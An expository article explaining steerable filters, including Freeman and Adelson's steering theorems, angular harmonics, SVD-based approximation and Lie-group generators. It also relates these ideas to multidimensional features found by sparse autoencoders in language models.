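# Steerable filters and how direction within a feature subspace encodes a continuous value

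## What steerable filters are and what it means for a direction to carry a value

A steerable filter is an image filter whose rotated versions are all weighted sums of a few fixed filters. Freeman and Adelson (1990) named the technique in *Steerable Filters for Early Vision, Image Analysis, and Wavelet Decomposition*, and engineers have since used it to analyse texture and motion, find contours and remove noise from photographs. The same mathematics extends to shifts, changes of size and other continuous transformations. It is also relevant to the study of trained neural networks, which sometimes represent one thing with several numbers. Steerable filters are a case where we can work out exactly what such numbers mean together.

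### Filters, responses and steering

A digital image is a grid of brightness values, and a filter is a smaller grid of numbers, called weights. Applying a filter to a patch of an image means multiplying each brightness value by the weight over it and adding up the products. The sum, called the filter response, is the dot product of the filter with the patch. Repeating this at every position in the image produces a new image made of responses. If the weights are positive on the left half of the filter and equally negative on the right, a uniform patch gives a response of zero, and a patch with a vertical boundary between light and dark gives a large one.

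The patch and the filter are both lists of numbers. A patch of 15 by 15 pixels is a list of 225 numbers, so it is also a point, or vector, in a 225-dimensional space. All the weighted sums of two filters of that size form a plane through the origin, which is a two-dimensional subspace. Three filters, none a weighted sum of the other two, span a three-dimensional subspace, and so on. A vector in the two-filter plane has a length, which Pythagoras's theorem gives from its two coordinates, and a direction, which is its angle from a chosen axis.

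Freeman (1992), in *Steerable Filters and Local Analysis of Image Structure*, introduces steering with the smallest example there is. Start from a Gaussian, the round bell-shaped bump e^−(x²+y²), and take its slope in the horizontal direction, which is −2x·e^−(x²+y²). As a picture, this filter is a pair of soft blobs side by side, one positive and one negative. Its vertical counterpart, −2y·e^−(x²+y²), is the same pair of blobs turned by 90 degrees, one above the other. The filter at any other angle θ is then

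G(θ) = cos θ · G(0°) + sin θ · G(90°).

The filter at 60 degrees is half of the horizontal filter plus 0.87 of the vertical one. This sum is an exact copy of the original pair of blobs, rotated to the new angle. The two fixed filters are called the basis filters, and the weights cos θ and sin θ are called the interpolation functions. The weights depend only on the angle, not on the image.

Because a response is a sum of products, the same weights that combine the two filters also combine their responses, so filtering an image twice is enough to compute the response at every angle. Freeman illustrates this with an image of a plain disk. The horizontal filter gives a response image that is light along one side of the disk and dark along the opposite side, and fades to nothing at the top and bottom, where the rim runs horizontally. The vertical filter gives the same pattern rotated 90 degrees.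 Adding the two response images in the proportions for 60 degrees puts the light and dark crescents at 60 degrees, the same result as running the rotated filter over the disk.

### Length and direction

The two basis responses to a patch form its response vector. If the patch contains a single straight edge and the responses are 3 and 4, the vector has length 5 and points at about 53 degrees. This is the angle at which the steered filter would respond most strongly, and so the direction in which the brightness changes fastest. Doubling the contrast of the edge changes the responses to 6 and 8, which doubles the length to 10 but leaves the direction at 53 degrees. Turning the original patch by 90 degrees changes the responses to −4 and 3, which keeps the length at 5 but moves the direction to 143 degrees. As the patch keeps turning, its response vector moves around a circle, which is its orbit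 under rotation.

A quantity is *invariant* to a transformation if it stays the same when the input is transformed, and *equivariant* if it changes in a matching and predictable way. Under rotation, the length of this response vector is invariant and its direction is equivariant, because the direction turns by exactly the same angle as the patch.

Phase, the position of a pattern within its cycle of light and dark, behaves similarly. Here the two filters are a quadrature pair, meaning they have the same frequency content but their phases differ by 90 degrees, like a cosine and a sine. The length of the two-number response is called the local amplitude, and its direction is called the local phase. *Filter Banks*, a chapter of an MIT textbook on vision, illustrates the difference with an image of several squares, some solid and some outlined, some lighter than the background and some darker.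 The local amplitude marks all their boundaries in the same way, so it works well for detecting boundaries but can't distinguish a solid square from an outlined one. The local phase contains the information that distinguishes one kind of boundary from another.

An engineer who designs a set of filters knows what a direction in their subspace means. The meaning is harder to determine in a system that nobody designed by hand, when a feature turns out to occupy several dimensions. The length of the feature's vector plausibly measures how strongly the feature is present, but its direction also varies from one example to the next. This variation may be noise, in which case it makes sense to average over many examples and keep the mean direction. Or the direction may encode the value of a continuous variable such as orientation or phase, in which case averaging destroys that information.

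If edges of equal contrast are spread evenly over all orientations, their response vectors average to zero, even though every edge produces a strong response. A blank patch with a little camera noise produces two small random responses, which also define a direction, but that direction is meaningless. Variation in direction alone is therefore weak evidence that the direction encodes a value. It must vary systematically with something in the input, which can be tested most directly by transforming the input and tracking the response vector.

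### Features in trained networks

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. The numbers a layer produces for a given input, called its activations, form a vector, often with thousands of entries. People who try to explain how networks work usually want to split this vector into features, parts that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a curve in an image or a topic in a text. Much of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) describe in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* as the claims that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and that a model's state is a sum of a few such representations. On this view, each feature has its own fixed direction and inputs differ only in how far their activations extend along it, so the direction identifies the feature and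 cannot also carry a value.

Engels and colleagues dispute the claim about one-dimensional lines. They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of one or more numbers to each input on which it is active. A feature that needs several numbers is not always genuinely multidimensional, because the list might combine several simpler features. They therefore call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of its coordinates, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of place names might be independent parts, while dog breeds would be parts that never occur together if each breed had its own direction. A circle does not split in either way. If a point lies on a circle of radius 5 and one coordinate is 3, the other must be 4 or −4, so the coordinates are far from independent, and both are nonzero over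 most of the circle.

The most popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at a time. Two dictionary directions would be enough to span the plane of a two-dimensional feature, but both would have to be active nearly every time the feature appeared, which would raise the penalty. Engels and colleagues argue that the SAE will probably learn many directions in the same plane instead, so each point on the circle lies close to one of them.

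For a feature like the edge above, the result would be a dictionary with one entry for edges near 0 degrees, another for edges near 20 degrees, and so on round the circle. A researcher who went through the entries one at a time would find a set of neat, separate detectors, and might never notice that they were samples of a single continuous quantity. The small differences between an actual edge and its nearest entry would look like reconstruction error. To get round this, Engels and colleagues group dictionary entries whose directions are similar and examine each group as a whole. (A later design, the block-sparse featurizer, builds the grouping into the dictionary from the start.)

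In GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, their groups included one in which the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and others that did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Another dimension of each group measures what they call intensity, which appears as the radius of the circle, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. This resembles an edge's response vector, in which length represents strength and direction represents a position on a cycle. But we can't rotate a sentence by 20 degrees, as we could an image, and check that the angle changes, and an orderly circle in a plot doesn't show whether the model computes with the angle.

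### The idea before 1991

The cosine-and-sine rule and the practice of reading length and direction separately both predate Freeman and Adelson, and come partly from pattern recognition. In *Canonical Decomposition of Steerable Functions*, Hel-Or and Teo credit Shun-ichi Amari with first proposing the use of Lie groups, which describe continuous transformations, to detect invariant features. Amari sought invariance by normalising the features so that transforming the pattern would no longer matter. This approach requires a set of features that is closed under the transformation, meaning that a transformed feature is still a weighted sum of features in the set. Hel-Or and Teo call such a set an equivariant function space. Their simplest example is the pair cos φ and sin φ, because rotating either one gives a weighted sum of the two. The search for invariant features thus led to the spaces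 that steering needs, in which features change predictably under transformation.

Another root is the work of the Swedish researcher Gösta Granlund, who developed an operator for describing the orientation of edges and lines while visiting MIT in 1974 and published it in 1978. According to *Filtering and Features*, a history by the Computer Vision Laboratory (CVL) at Linköping University, it was probably the first documented use in computer vision of filters that analyse frequency locally. Its output was a vector at twice the angle of the line. The angle is doubled because a line turned by 180 degrees is the same line, and doubling turns the vector by 360 degrees, back to where it started. A CVL tutorial credits Hans Knutsson with a consistent way of estimating this vector from quadrature filters.

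The Linköping researchers explicitly used a vector's direction to represent the kind of structure present and its length to represent how certain the measurement is. CVL states the underlying principle that the certainty of a measure must never be mixed up with its value. When data are missing, for instance, one should leave the value unspecified and set the certainty to zero, instead of carelessly setting the value itself to zero. This representation satisfies the rule automatically, because a vector of length zero has no direction.

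Steering also depends on how faithfully the direction follows the image, and small filters on a pixel grid only approximate smooth ones. Per-Erik Danielsson compared several derivative filters in 1980 and concluded that the Sobel operators, a common pair of three-by-three filters for horizontal and vertical slope, came closest to turning exactly with the image. In *Anisotropic Nonstationary Image Estimation and Its Applications*, Knutsson, Wilson and Granlund (1983) restored noisy pictures with a weighted sum of three fixed estimators, varying the weights from place to place to account for the lines in the image. CVL says that this kind of adaptive filtering "later came to be termed steerable filters", and the claim is fair as far as the architecture goes.

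The third line of work came from the study of biological vision. A receptive field is the pattern of light and dark to which a nerve cell in the visual system responds. *Representation of local geometry in the visual system* (Koenderink and van Doorn, 1987) showed that filters shaped like certain receptive fields compute the exact derivatives of a blurred image. These filters closely resemble the receptive fields of well-known cells in the primary visual cortex. One can calculate geometric properties, such as the curvature of an edge, from a few filter responses at one point, but the responses must be taken together, as coordinates.

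By the end of the 1980s, steering a first derivative was routine. Freeman calls it well known, and Perona, in *Deformable kernels for early vision*, notes that common versions of the Canny edge detector, a standard program for tracing outlines, relied on it. Freeman also names Koenderink and van Doorn, and Knutsson and his colleagues, as earlier users of the same arrangement of fixed filters and adjustable weights. But there was no general account of how many basis filters other filters need, or with what weights. *The design and use of steerable filters* (Freeman and Adelson, 1991) gave one for a broad class of filters, which made it possible to write a filter's output as an explicit function of orientation.

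Perona pointed out that the two-filter example has poor orientation selectivity. It responds to edges over a wide range of angles and does badly at junctions, where edges of different orientations meet. Filters that respond to a narrower range of angles need more basis filters, and for most of the filters that interested Perona, no finite number of basis filters gives an exact result.

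## Turning an oriented filter to any angle with a few fixed filters

The number of basis filters a filter needs depends on how its weights vary around a circle drawn about its centre. For the horizontal slope filter, −2x·e^−(x²+y²), the weights around such a circle follow one cycle of an upside-down cosine. Going anticlockwise from the right, they start at their lowest value, rise through zero at the top, peak on the left and fall back through zero at the bottom. A circle of a different size gives the same curve with a different height. Rotating the filter shifts the curve sideways. Any shifted cosine is a weighted sum of a cosine and a sine of the same frequency, so two basis filters are enough.

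Most filters give more complicated curves, but a Fourier series splits a periodic curve into cosines and sines, and each of those shifts in the same simple way. Freeman and Adelson based their general account on this.

### Splitting a filter into angular harmonics

Describe each point of the filter by its distance r from the centre and its angle φ. The Fourier series of the filter f in the angle is

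f(r, φ) = Σ aₙ(r) · e^(inφ), with n running from −N to N.

Here e^(inφ) means cos nφ + i·sin nφ, where i is the square root of −1. It repeats n times per full turn, so each term is an angular harmonic, and the coefficient aₙ(r) is the strength of that harmonic at distance r. The series includes negative values of n because a real cosine is made of two exponentials, as in cos φ = ½e^(iφ) + ½e^(−iφ).

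The next step is to count the values of n for which the coefficient is nonzero at some radius. Freeman calls this count T. Positive and negative frequencies count separately, so a filter whose weights vary as cos φ has T = 2. A filter whose weights vary as 1 + cos φ has T = 3, because the constant term adds only the frequency n = 0.

Rotating the filter by θ means replacing φ with φ − θ. The nth term then becomes aₙ(r) · e^(−inθ) · e^(inφ), which is the old term multiplied by a number that depends only on n and θ. Rotation therefore changes the phase of each harmonic but not its strength, and it adds no new harmonics.

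### The steering condition and the three theorems

Suppose we keep copies of a filter at M fixed angles θ₁ to θ_M. Writing F(θ) for the filter turned to angle θ, the steering condition is that

F(θ) = k₁(θ)·F(θ₁) + k₂(θ)·F(θ₂) + … + k_M(θ)·F(θ_M)

for every θ. The functions k₁ to k_M are the interpolation functions. Freeman and Adelson's first theorem is that the condition holds if and only if these functions satisfy

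e^(inθ) = k₁(θ)·e^(inθ₁) + k₂(θ)·e^(inθ₂) + … + k_M(θ)·e^(inθ_M)

for each n from 0 to N whose coefficient aₙ(r) is non-zero. A problem about whole filters thus shrinks to a handful of equations in ordinary numbers.

The theorem follows from substituting the Fourier series into both sides of the steering condition. The harmonics are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, so the two sides are equal only if their coefficients match for every harmonic. For the nth harmonic, the left side has the coefficient aₙ(r)·e^(−inθ), and the right side has aₙ(r) times the weighted sum of the terms e^(−inθⱼ). If aₙ(r) is zero everywhere, both coefficients are zero and the harmonic doesn't constrain the weights. Otherwise aₙ(r) cancels, leaving the equation in the theorem with −n in place of n. With a real filter and real weights, the equations for n and −n are complex conjugates,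 so solving one solves both.

Since aₙ(r) cancels, the weights depend on which harmonics the filter contains but not on their strengths. Freeman illustrates this with two angular profiles, 0.25 cos 3φ + 0.75 cos φ and 0.25 cos 3φ − 1.25 cos φ. They look quite different, but both contain only the frequencies ±1 and ±3, so the same four interpolation functions steer both.

The second theorem gives the minimum number of basis filters. There must be at least T of them, even if they can have any shape and need not be rotated copies of the original. Freeman outlines a proof that projects both sides of the steering equation onto the harmonics and compares the ranks of matrices. In essence, if M basis filters are enough, the nth harmonic of the left side is aₙ(r)·e^(−inθ), and that of the right side is a sum of the functions k₁(θ) to k_M(θ), each multiplied by something that depends only on r. Dividing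 by aₙ(r) at a radius where it is not zero shows that e^(−inθ), as a function of θ, is a weighted sum of the M interpolation functions. The same is true for all T frequencies in the filter. These T exponentials are linearly independent, and weighted sums of M functions can fill at most M dimensions, so M must be at least T.

T basis filters are also enough, because the filter's T harmonics can be used as the basis. T rotated copies of the filter can be used instead, provided that their angles make the equations solvable.

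Freeman and Adelson showed that every filter with finitely many angular harmonics is steerable, and Perona's theorem adds that no other filters are. *Principled Design and Implementation of Steerable Detectors* (2018) defines a filter as steerable if its rotated versions span a finite-dimensional space, and from this derives the same condition, that only finitely many angular harmonics are non-zero.

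The third theorem is a shortcut for filters written in terms of x and y. If a filter is a polynomial of order N multiplied by a round window, such as a Gaussian, then 2N + 1 basis filters are enough. If the polynomial's terms all have even degree or all have odd degree, N + 1 are enough. This is because x = r cos φ and y = r sin φ contain only the angular frequencies 1 and −1, and multiplying two terms adds their frequencies. A term such as x²y can therefore contain only the frequencies 3, 1, −1 and −3. A polynomial of order N can contain at most the 2N + 1 whole-number frequencies from −N to N, and if its terms are all even or all odd, it can contain only every other one, which leaves at most N + 1.

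Every derivative of a Gaussian is a polynomial of this single-parity kind times a Gaussian, so the nth derivative needs at most n + 1 basis filters. The third theorem gives a sufficient number of filters, which may not be the smallest. Freeman's example is x² + y², an even polynomial of order two, for which the theorem gives three basis filters. But one is enough, because x² + y² equals r², which doesn't change under rotation.

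### The first and second derivatives worked out

In polar form the first derivative of the Gaussian is −2r·e^(−r²)·cos φ. Its only frequencies are 1 and −1, so T = 2 and there is one equation to solve, the one for n = 1. With basis angles of 0 and 90 degrees, e^(iθ₁) is 1 and e^(iθ₂) is i, and the equation reads

cos θ + i·sin θ = k₁(θ) + i·k₂(θ).

Matching the real and imaginary parts gives k₁ = cos θ and k₂ = sin θ, the familiar weights.

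The second derivative in the x direction is (4x² − 2)·e^−(x²+y²). Seen as a picture, it is a dark bar between two lighter ones, so it responds to lines where the first derivative responds to edges. Since x² = r²(1 + cos 2φ)/2, the filter in polar form is (2r² − 2 + 2r² cos 2φ)·e^(−r²). It contains the frequencies 0, 2 and −2, so T = 3. Freeman places the three copies at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The equation for n = 0 requires the three weights to add up to one, and the equation for n = 2 requires

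e^(2iθ) = k₁ + k₂·e^(i·120°) + k₃·e^(i·240°).

The angles in this equation are twice the basis angles, so they lie evenly around the full circle. The solution is

kⱼ(θ) = ⅓ [1 + 2 cos 2(θ − θⱼ)].

The weights add up to one because three cosines spaced 120 degrees apart sum to zero. The same cancellation removes the unwanted terms from the n = 2 equation and leaves e^(2iθ).

To turn the filter to 30 degrees, put θ = 30° into the formula. The copies at 0 and 60 degrees are both 30 degrees away. Doubling gives 60 degrees, whose cosine is ½, so each gets a weight of ⅓(1 + 1) = ⅔. The copy at 120 degrees is 90 degrees away. Doubling gives 180 degrees, whose cosine is −1, so its weight is ⅓(1 − 2) = −⅓. Hence

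F(30°) = ⅔·F(0°) + ⅔·F(60°) − ⅓·F(120°).

The copy at 120 degrees needs a negative weight because a plain average of the copies at 0 and 60 degrees would vary only half as much with angle as a filter at 30 degrees should. On a circle of fixed radius, the copy at 0 degrees has the values A + B cos 2φ, and the other copies have the same values rotated. A filter at 30 degrees should therefore equal A + B at φ = 30°. The copies at 0 and 60 degrees both equal A + ½B there, and so does their average. The copy at 120 degrees equals A − B, so adding two thirds of each of the first two copies and subtracting a third of this one gives exactly A + B.

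Rotated copies are not the only possible basis. Expanding the rotated polynomial gives

F(θ) = cos²θ · (4x² − 2)·G + 2 cos θ sin θ · 4xy·G + sin²θ · (4y² − 2)·G,

where G is the Gaussian. This also uses three basis filters, and each of them is a function of x times a function of y. Such a filter is called separable, and a computer can apply it as a row filter followed by a column filter. On a 15 by 15 grid, this takes 30 multiplications per pixel instead of 225. Three separable filters therefore cost 90 multiplications, less than a single ordinary filter at one angle. Freeman notes that it can be worth using the whole separable basis even when only one orientation is needed.

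### Steering the responses

As with the first derivative, the weights that steer the filters also steer their responses, so the rotated filter itself is rarely needed. Suppose the three copies give responses of 4, 7 and −2 to some patch. The filter at 30 degrees would give ⅔·4 + ⅔·7 − ⅓·(−2) = 8. This is larger than any of the three responses because the pattern in the patch lies at an angle between those of the copies.

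Freeman's general architecture follows from this. It filters the image once with a fixed bank of basis filters, multiplies each response image by a gain map that holds the value of the corresponding interpolation function at each pixel, and sums the results. Because the chosen angle can differ from pixel to pixel, the filter can be aligned with the local structure everywhere in the image without filtering it again. A later section covers how to estimate the local orientation.

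The theorems are about smooth functions, but steering also works for real filters, which are small grids of numbers. This is because sampling a weighted sum of functions gives the same numbers as taking the weighted sum of their samples. However, Simoncelli and Farid (1996) caution in *Steerable Wedge Filters for Local Orientation Analysis* that if the grid is too coarse for the filter's fine detail, sampling distorts the filter's response to different orientations, even though the weights still work. They avoided this by sampling their filters on a 63 by 63 grid and then repeatedly blurring and shrinking them to 7 by 7.

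### Choosing the angles

The first theorem allows any basis angles for which the equations have a solution, but some choices are much better than others. Copies of the first derivative at 0 and 180 degrees are useless because one is the negative of the other. Copies at 0 and 10 degrees work in principle, but reaching 90 degrees requires weights of about −5.67 and 5.76, so the result is a small difference between two large numbers.

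Noise in the image does no extra harm here, because the steered response is exactly what the rotated filter would have given. But steering can amplify errors that enter after filtering, such as rounding. If the two responses have independent errors of equal size, the error in the steered response is about eight times larger. With copies at 0 and 90 degrees, it is no larger. The same is true of the second derivative with copies at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, because the squares of the weights add up to one at every θ.

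Freeman therefore recommends spacing the angles equally between 0 and 180 degrees. This suits filters like the Gaussian derivatives, which contain only odd or only even harmonics, so that a half turn either reproduces the filter or reverses its sign. The same symmetry prevents these filters from distinguishing some patterns. When Simoncelli and Farid plotted the squared response of a standard set (a fourth derivative and its quadrature partner) against angle, a line that stopped at the centre of the filter produced two equal peaks 180 degrees apart, just as a line that runs straight through does.

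Their wedge filters solve this by including every harmonic from 1 to N, odd and even, so the copies have to spread around the whole circle. However, equal spacing can fail. A filter with harmonics 1 and 2 has T = 4, but four copies at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees cannot steer it. Turning by 90 degrees only flips the sign of the second harmonic, so no combination of these copies can put it in an intermediate position. Simoncelli and Farid derive their weights by inverting a matrix built from 2N equally spaced angles. They describe this matrix as invertible, but sin Nθ is zero at all of those angles, so the matrix has a column of zeros and no inverse. Adding one copy, for a total of 2N + 1, fixes the problem, as does the more compact design they go on to use, which has an even and an odd filter at each of N angles.

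### How many harmonics a narrow filter needs

Each harmonic added to a wedge filter narrows the range of angles to which the filter responds, but also adds two filters to the basis. The responses to the arms of a cross or a corner blur together with ten basis filters (N = 5) and become separate with 18 (N = 9).

We can quantify this trade-off using a filter's tuning curve, the graph of its response against the angle of a pattern. As an example, we take the curve to be a Gaussian with a standard deviation σ of 30 degrees, wrapped around the circle so that its tails overlap. The coefficient of its nth harmonic is proportional to e^(−n²σ²/2), with σ in radians. The harmonic's energy is the square of this coefficient, so it is proportional to e^(−n²σ²).

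Thirty degrees is 0.524 radians, so σ² is 0.274. The first five harmonics then have energies of 0.760, 0.334, 0.085, 0.012 and 0.001, which add up to 1.193. Dividing by the total gives each harmonic's share of the non-constant energy:

| Standard deviation | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 | n = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 64% | 28% | 7% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 15 degrees | 32% | 26% | 19% | 12% | 6% | 3% |

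For a curve 30 degrees wide, the first three harmonics contain almost 99 per cent of the non-constant energy. Together with the constant term, they require seven basis filters. For a curve half as wide, the first three harmonics contain only 77 per cent of that energy. Exceeding 98 per cent requires six harmonics, which brings the total to 13 basis filters.

Both curves contain infinitely many harmonics, so no finite basis reproduces either of them exactly. Truncating the series, which means cutting it off after a few terms, gives a slightly different curve that steers perfectly. The error is larger in amplitude than in energy, since an error of 1.1 per cent in energy is an error of about 11 per cent in amplitude. When the 30-degree curve is truncated after the third harmonic, its peak drops to 94 per cent of its proper height. The far side of the curve, which should be flat at zero, ripples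 between about plus 4 per cent of the original peak height at 135 degrees from the peak and minus 4 per cent at 180 degrees. A strong pattern can therefore produce a faint response in a filter pointing the opposite way.

These figures apply to a filter that distinguishes all 360 degrees, as an edge filter does when it separates light-to-dark edges from dark-to-light ones. If a half turn doesn't change the response, as with a line filter, the odd harmonics are zero. A tuning curve with the same 30-degree spread then has 96 per cent of its non-constant energy in the second harmonic.

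### Finding the best approximation

Perona wanted to use long, thin filters, which locate edges precisely but have infinitely many harmonics. To approximate one as well as possible with a given number of basis filters, he used the singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a table of numbers as a sum of simpler tables.

The filter's weights can be arranged in a table with a row for each angle and a column for each pixel. Perona's experiments used 128 angles and filters of 128 by 128 pixels, which would make a table of 128 rows and 16,384 columns. The decomposition writes the table as a sum of layers. Each layer multiplies a basis filter, which is a list of pixel weights, by its interpolation function, which is a list of angle weights, and by a positive number called the singular value, which measures how much the layer contributes. Keeping the n layers with the largest singular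 values gives the smallest total squared error that any n basis filters can achieve.

For rotations there is a quicker route than decomposing the whole table:

1. Take the dot product of the filter with a copy of itself turned by θ, for every θ. This gives a function h(θ), the filter's autocorrelation under rotation.
2. Take the Fourier series of h. Its nth coefficient is the energy of the filter's nth harmonic, so it is never negative.
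3. Sort the harmonics by energy. The square roots of the energies are the singular values.
4. Keep harmonics from the top of the list until the error is tolerable. The overall error is the square root of the total energy discarded. The largest singular value discarded gives a separate bound, on the error in the responses to the worst possible patch of unit length.
5. To get the basis filter for each harmonic, average the rotated copies of the original filter, weighting each copy by the matching complex exponential.

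Perona tried this on second derivatives of Gaussians with three different shapes, each combined with its quadrature partner into one complex-valued filter. To reach an error of 10 per cent, a round Gaussian needed three components, one twice as long as it was wide needed six, and one three times as long as it was wide needed ten. Each component is also complex, so it stands for a pair of real filters. For the longest filter, the error was 52 per cent with four components, 13.9 per cent with nine and 2.2 per cent with 15, so each added component removed roughly a quarter of the remaining error.

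The approximation error is the same at every angle because the truncated filter rotates exactly. This matters in edge detection, where a filter that worked better at 0 degrees than at 20 would find more edges in some directions than in others.

Perona also gives reasons to compute with the harmonics instead of with rotated copies. The copies overlap, so calculations with them need more digits to reach the same precision. They also take more separable pieces to build. Two rotated copies of the longest filter needed seven and eight pieces to come within 1 per cent, while two of the harmonic basis filters needed one and three.

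### Why harmonics are the best basis

The decomposition gives harmonics, although in principle it could have given basis filters of any shape. Michaelis and Sommer (1994) explain why with a short argument in *A Lie group approach to steerable filters*, based on a pattern that shifts along a line and wraps around at the end. Rotation is exactly this kind of shift on any one circle around the centre of a filter.

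Take a pattern with only four positions and the values 3, 1, 0, 1. List its four shifted versions as the rows of a table:

| Shift | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

In a circulant matrix, each row is the previous row shifted cyclically by one place. The Fourier transform diagonalises every such matrix, so multiplying the matrix by a sampled harmonic returns the same harmonic multiplied by a number. The matrix here multiplies the constant list (1, 1, 1, 1) by 5 and the two one-cycle lists, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), by 3. It leaves the alternating list (1, −1, 1, −1) unchanged.

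Because the harmonics are orthogonal, this diagonalisation is also a singular value decomposition, with singular values of 5, 3, 3 and 1. Their squares sum to 44, as do the squares of the 16 entries in the table. Leaving out the alternating harmonic loses 1/44 of the energy, or about 2 per cent, and no other choice of three basis patterns loses less. Finer sampling brings the table as close as we like to the continuous case.

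The argument relies on the shift being periodic. The transformation alone determines the form of the harmonics, and the filter determines only which of them are strong. For rotations, the method gives the smallest basis. Michaelis and Sommer extend it to other transformations using the transformations' generators, which the next section covers, but they acknowledge that the basis is not always the smallest in those cases.

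Zhao and Blu (2020), in *The Fourier-Argand Representation*, derived the same basis for rotation in a different way. They looked for the N functions that minimise the squared error averaged over all rotations of a given pattern, with no other restriction. These functions are the pattern's own angular harmonics, hₖ(r)·e^(ikφ), taken in order of energy. They named this the Fourier-Argand basis and noted that optics researchers already knew the expansion as circular harmonics. Rotating the pattern by α multiplies the kth basis function by e^(−ikα), so its phase changes in proportion to the angle.

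Zhao and Blu compared the Fourier-Argand basis with the older method of fitting a polynomial times a round window. They approximated a Gaussian blob ten times as long as it is wide, using 31 basis functions for each method. The error was 2.4 per cent with the Fourier-Argand basis and 51 per cent with the degree-30 polynomial. Both methods used the same number of angular harmonics, so the difference must lie in how the filters vary with distance from the centre. The Fourier-Argand basis gives each harmonic its own radial profile, while the polynomial method fits them all through a single fixed window. High-degree polynomials are also numerically unstable, which limits how much adding terms can improve the fit.

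### Working with filters that already exist

Sometimes the filters are fixed in advance, for instance because they are built into hardware or are quick to compute, and only the weights remain to be chosen. For this case, Greenspan, Belongie and colleagues, in *Overcomplete Steerable Pyramid Filters and Rotation Invariance*, find the weights for each target angle that minimize the squared difference between the weighted sum of the filters and the true rotated filter. These weights are the solution to a set of linear equations involving the dot products between the filters.

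They applied the method to wave-like filters at four orientations. Each filter is complex-valued, and its complex conjugate serves as the filter pointing the opposite way, which makes eight filters spaced 45 degrees apart. A singular value decomposition of 360 rotated versions had shown that the first seven singular values made up about 99.5 per cent of the total, so eight filters seemed to be enough. The interpolated filters had a peak error of less than 1 per cent. This error varies with the angle and is zero at the eight original orientations, whereas the error of a truncated filter is the same in every direction.

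## Finding the subspace for any continuous transformation: generators and Lie groups

Angular harmonics suit rotation because rotating a filter changes only their phases. Shifting, stretching or shearing a filter requires other basis functions, and the theory of Lie groups gives a general way to find them. It starts from a very small transformation, which is easy to describe, and builds the large ones out of it.

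### From a small step to a full transformation

Let g(τ) denote transforming a function by an amount τ. For a rotation, g(τ) turns f(r, φ) into f(r, φ − τ), as in the previous section. For a translation along a line, it turns f(x) into f(x − τ), which moves the graph to the right by τ. In both families, applying two transformations in a row is the same as applying a single third one (rotating by 20 degrees and then 30 degrees is the same as rotating by 50 degrees), transforming by zero changes nothing, and every transformation has an inverse. The grouping of successive steps also doesn't matter, so each family is a group. A group like this is a Lie group if combining and inverting its transformations are smooth operations on the parameter. Both families have one parameter, τ.

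When τ is tiny, f(x − τ) is approximately f(x) − τ·f′(x). The generator L is the operator that τ multiplies in this approximation, so for translation L = −d/dx. For rotation it is L = −∂/∂φ, which in ordinary coordinates is y·∂/∂x − x·∂/∂y. (Some papers move the function the other way, which reverses the sign of L.)

Michaelis and Sommer recover a large transformation by repeating a small one. They split τ into n equal steps, each of which applies 1 + τL/n. As n grows, the result approaches the exponential map,

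g(τ) = e^(τL) = 1 + τL + τ²L²/2! + τ³L³/3! + …

Here L² means applying L twice. For translation, the right-hand side is the Taylor series of f(x − τ). For f(x) = x², applying L once gives −2x, applying it twice gives 2, and every later application gives zero. The series therefore stops at x² − 2τx + τ², which is (x − τ)². Every shifted copy of x² is a weighted sum of x², x and 1, so x² is steerable under translation.

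### The closure theorem

Put n functions in a column and call it Φ. If every transformed function is a weighted sum of the originals, then g(τ)Φ = A(τ)Φ for some matrix A(τ) of interpolation functions. Checking this directly would mean checking it for every τ. The central theorem of Hel-Or and Teo, which builds on Amari's work, replaces all those checks with one. The functions span an equivariant subspace if and only if

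LΦ = BΦ

for some matrix B of constants, and then A(τ) = e^(τB).

To prove this, first suppose LΦ = BΦ. Because L is linear and B contains only constants, L²Φ = L(BΦ) = B(LΦ) = B²Φ, and in the same way LᵐΦ = BᵐΦ for every m. Replacing each power of L in the exponential series with the same power of B gives e^(τL)Φ = e^(τB)Φ. Conversely, suppose g(τ)Φ = A(τ)Φ for every τ. Differentiating both sides at τ = 0 gives LΦ = A′(0)Φ, so LΦ = BΦ with the constant matrix B = A′(0).

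The two first derivatives of a Gaussian show how the test works. In polar form they are Gₓ = −2r·e^(−r²)·cos φ and G_y = −2r·e^(−r²)·sin φ. Applying L = −∂/∂φ to Gₓ gives G_y, so Gₓ alone fails the test. Applying L to G_y gives −Gₓ, which is nothing new, so the pair passes with

B = [0 1; −1 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Since B² is minus the identity matrix, the even powers in the exponential series add up to a cosine and the odd powers to a sine:

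e^(τB) = [cos τ sin τ; −sin τ cos τ].

The top row contains the familiar steering weights. Repeated small steps converge to the same matrix. Ten steps of 1 + τB/10, with τ equal to 90 degrees, turn a vector by 89.3 degrees and make it 13 per cent too long. With a thousand steps, it is about 0.1 per cent too long.

The same matrix B acts on the response vector v, which becomes e^(τB)v when the filters turn by τ and e^(−τB)v when the patch turns by τ instead. For the edge with responses 3 and 4, a quarter turn of the patch gives −4 and 3, as in the first section. The same rule holds for shifts. Changing the pattern's size also changes the area it covers, which adds a factor discussed in the next section.

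If a set of functions passes the test, every weighted sum of them is steerable. Conversely, if a filter is steerable with the fewest possible basis functions, each basis function is a weighted sum of transformed copies of the filter, so the basis passes the test. Finding steerable filters is therefore equivalent to finding equivariant subspaces.

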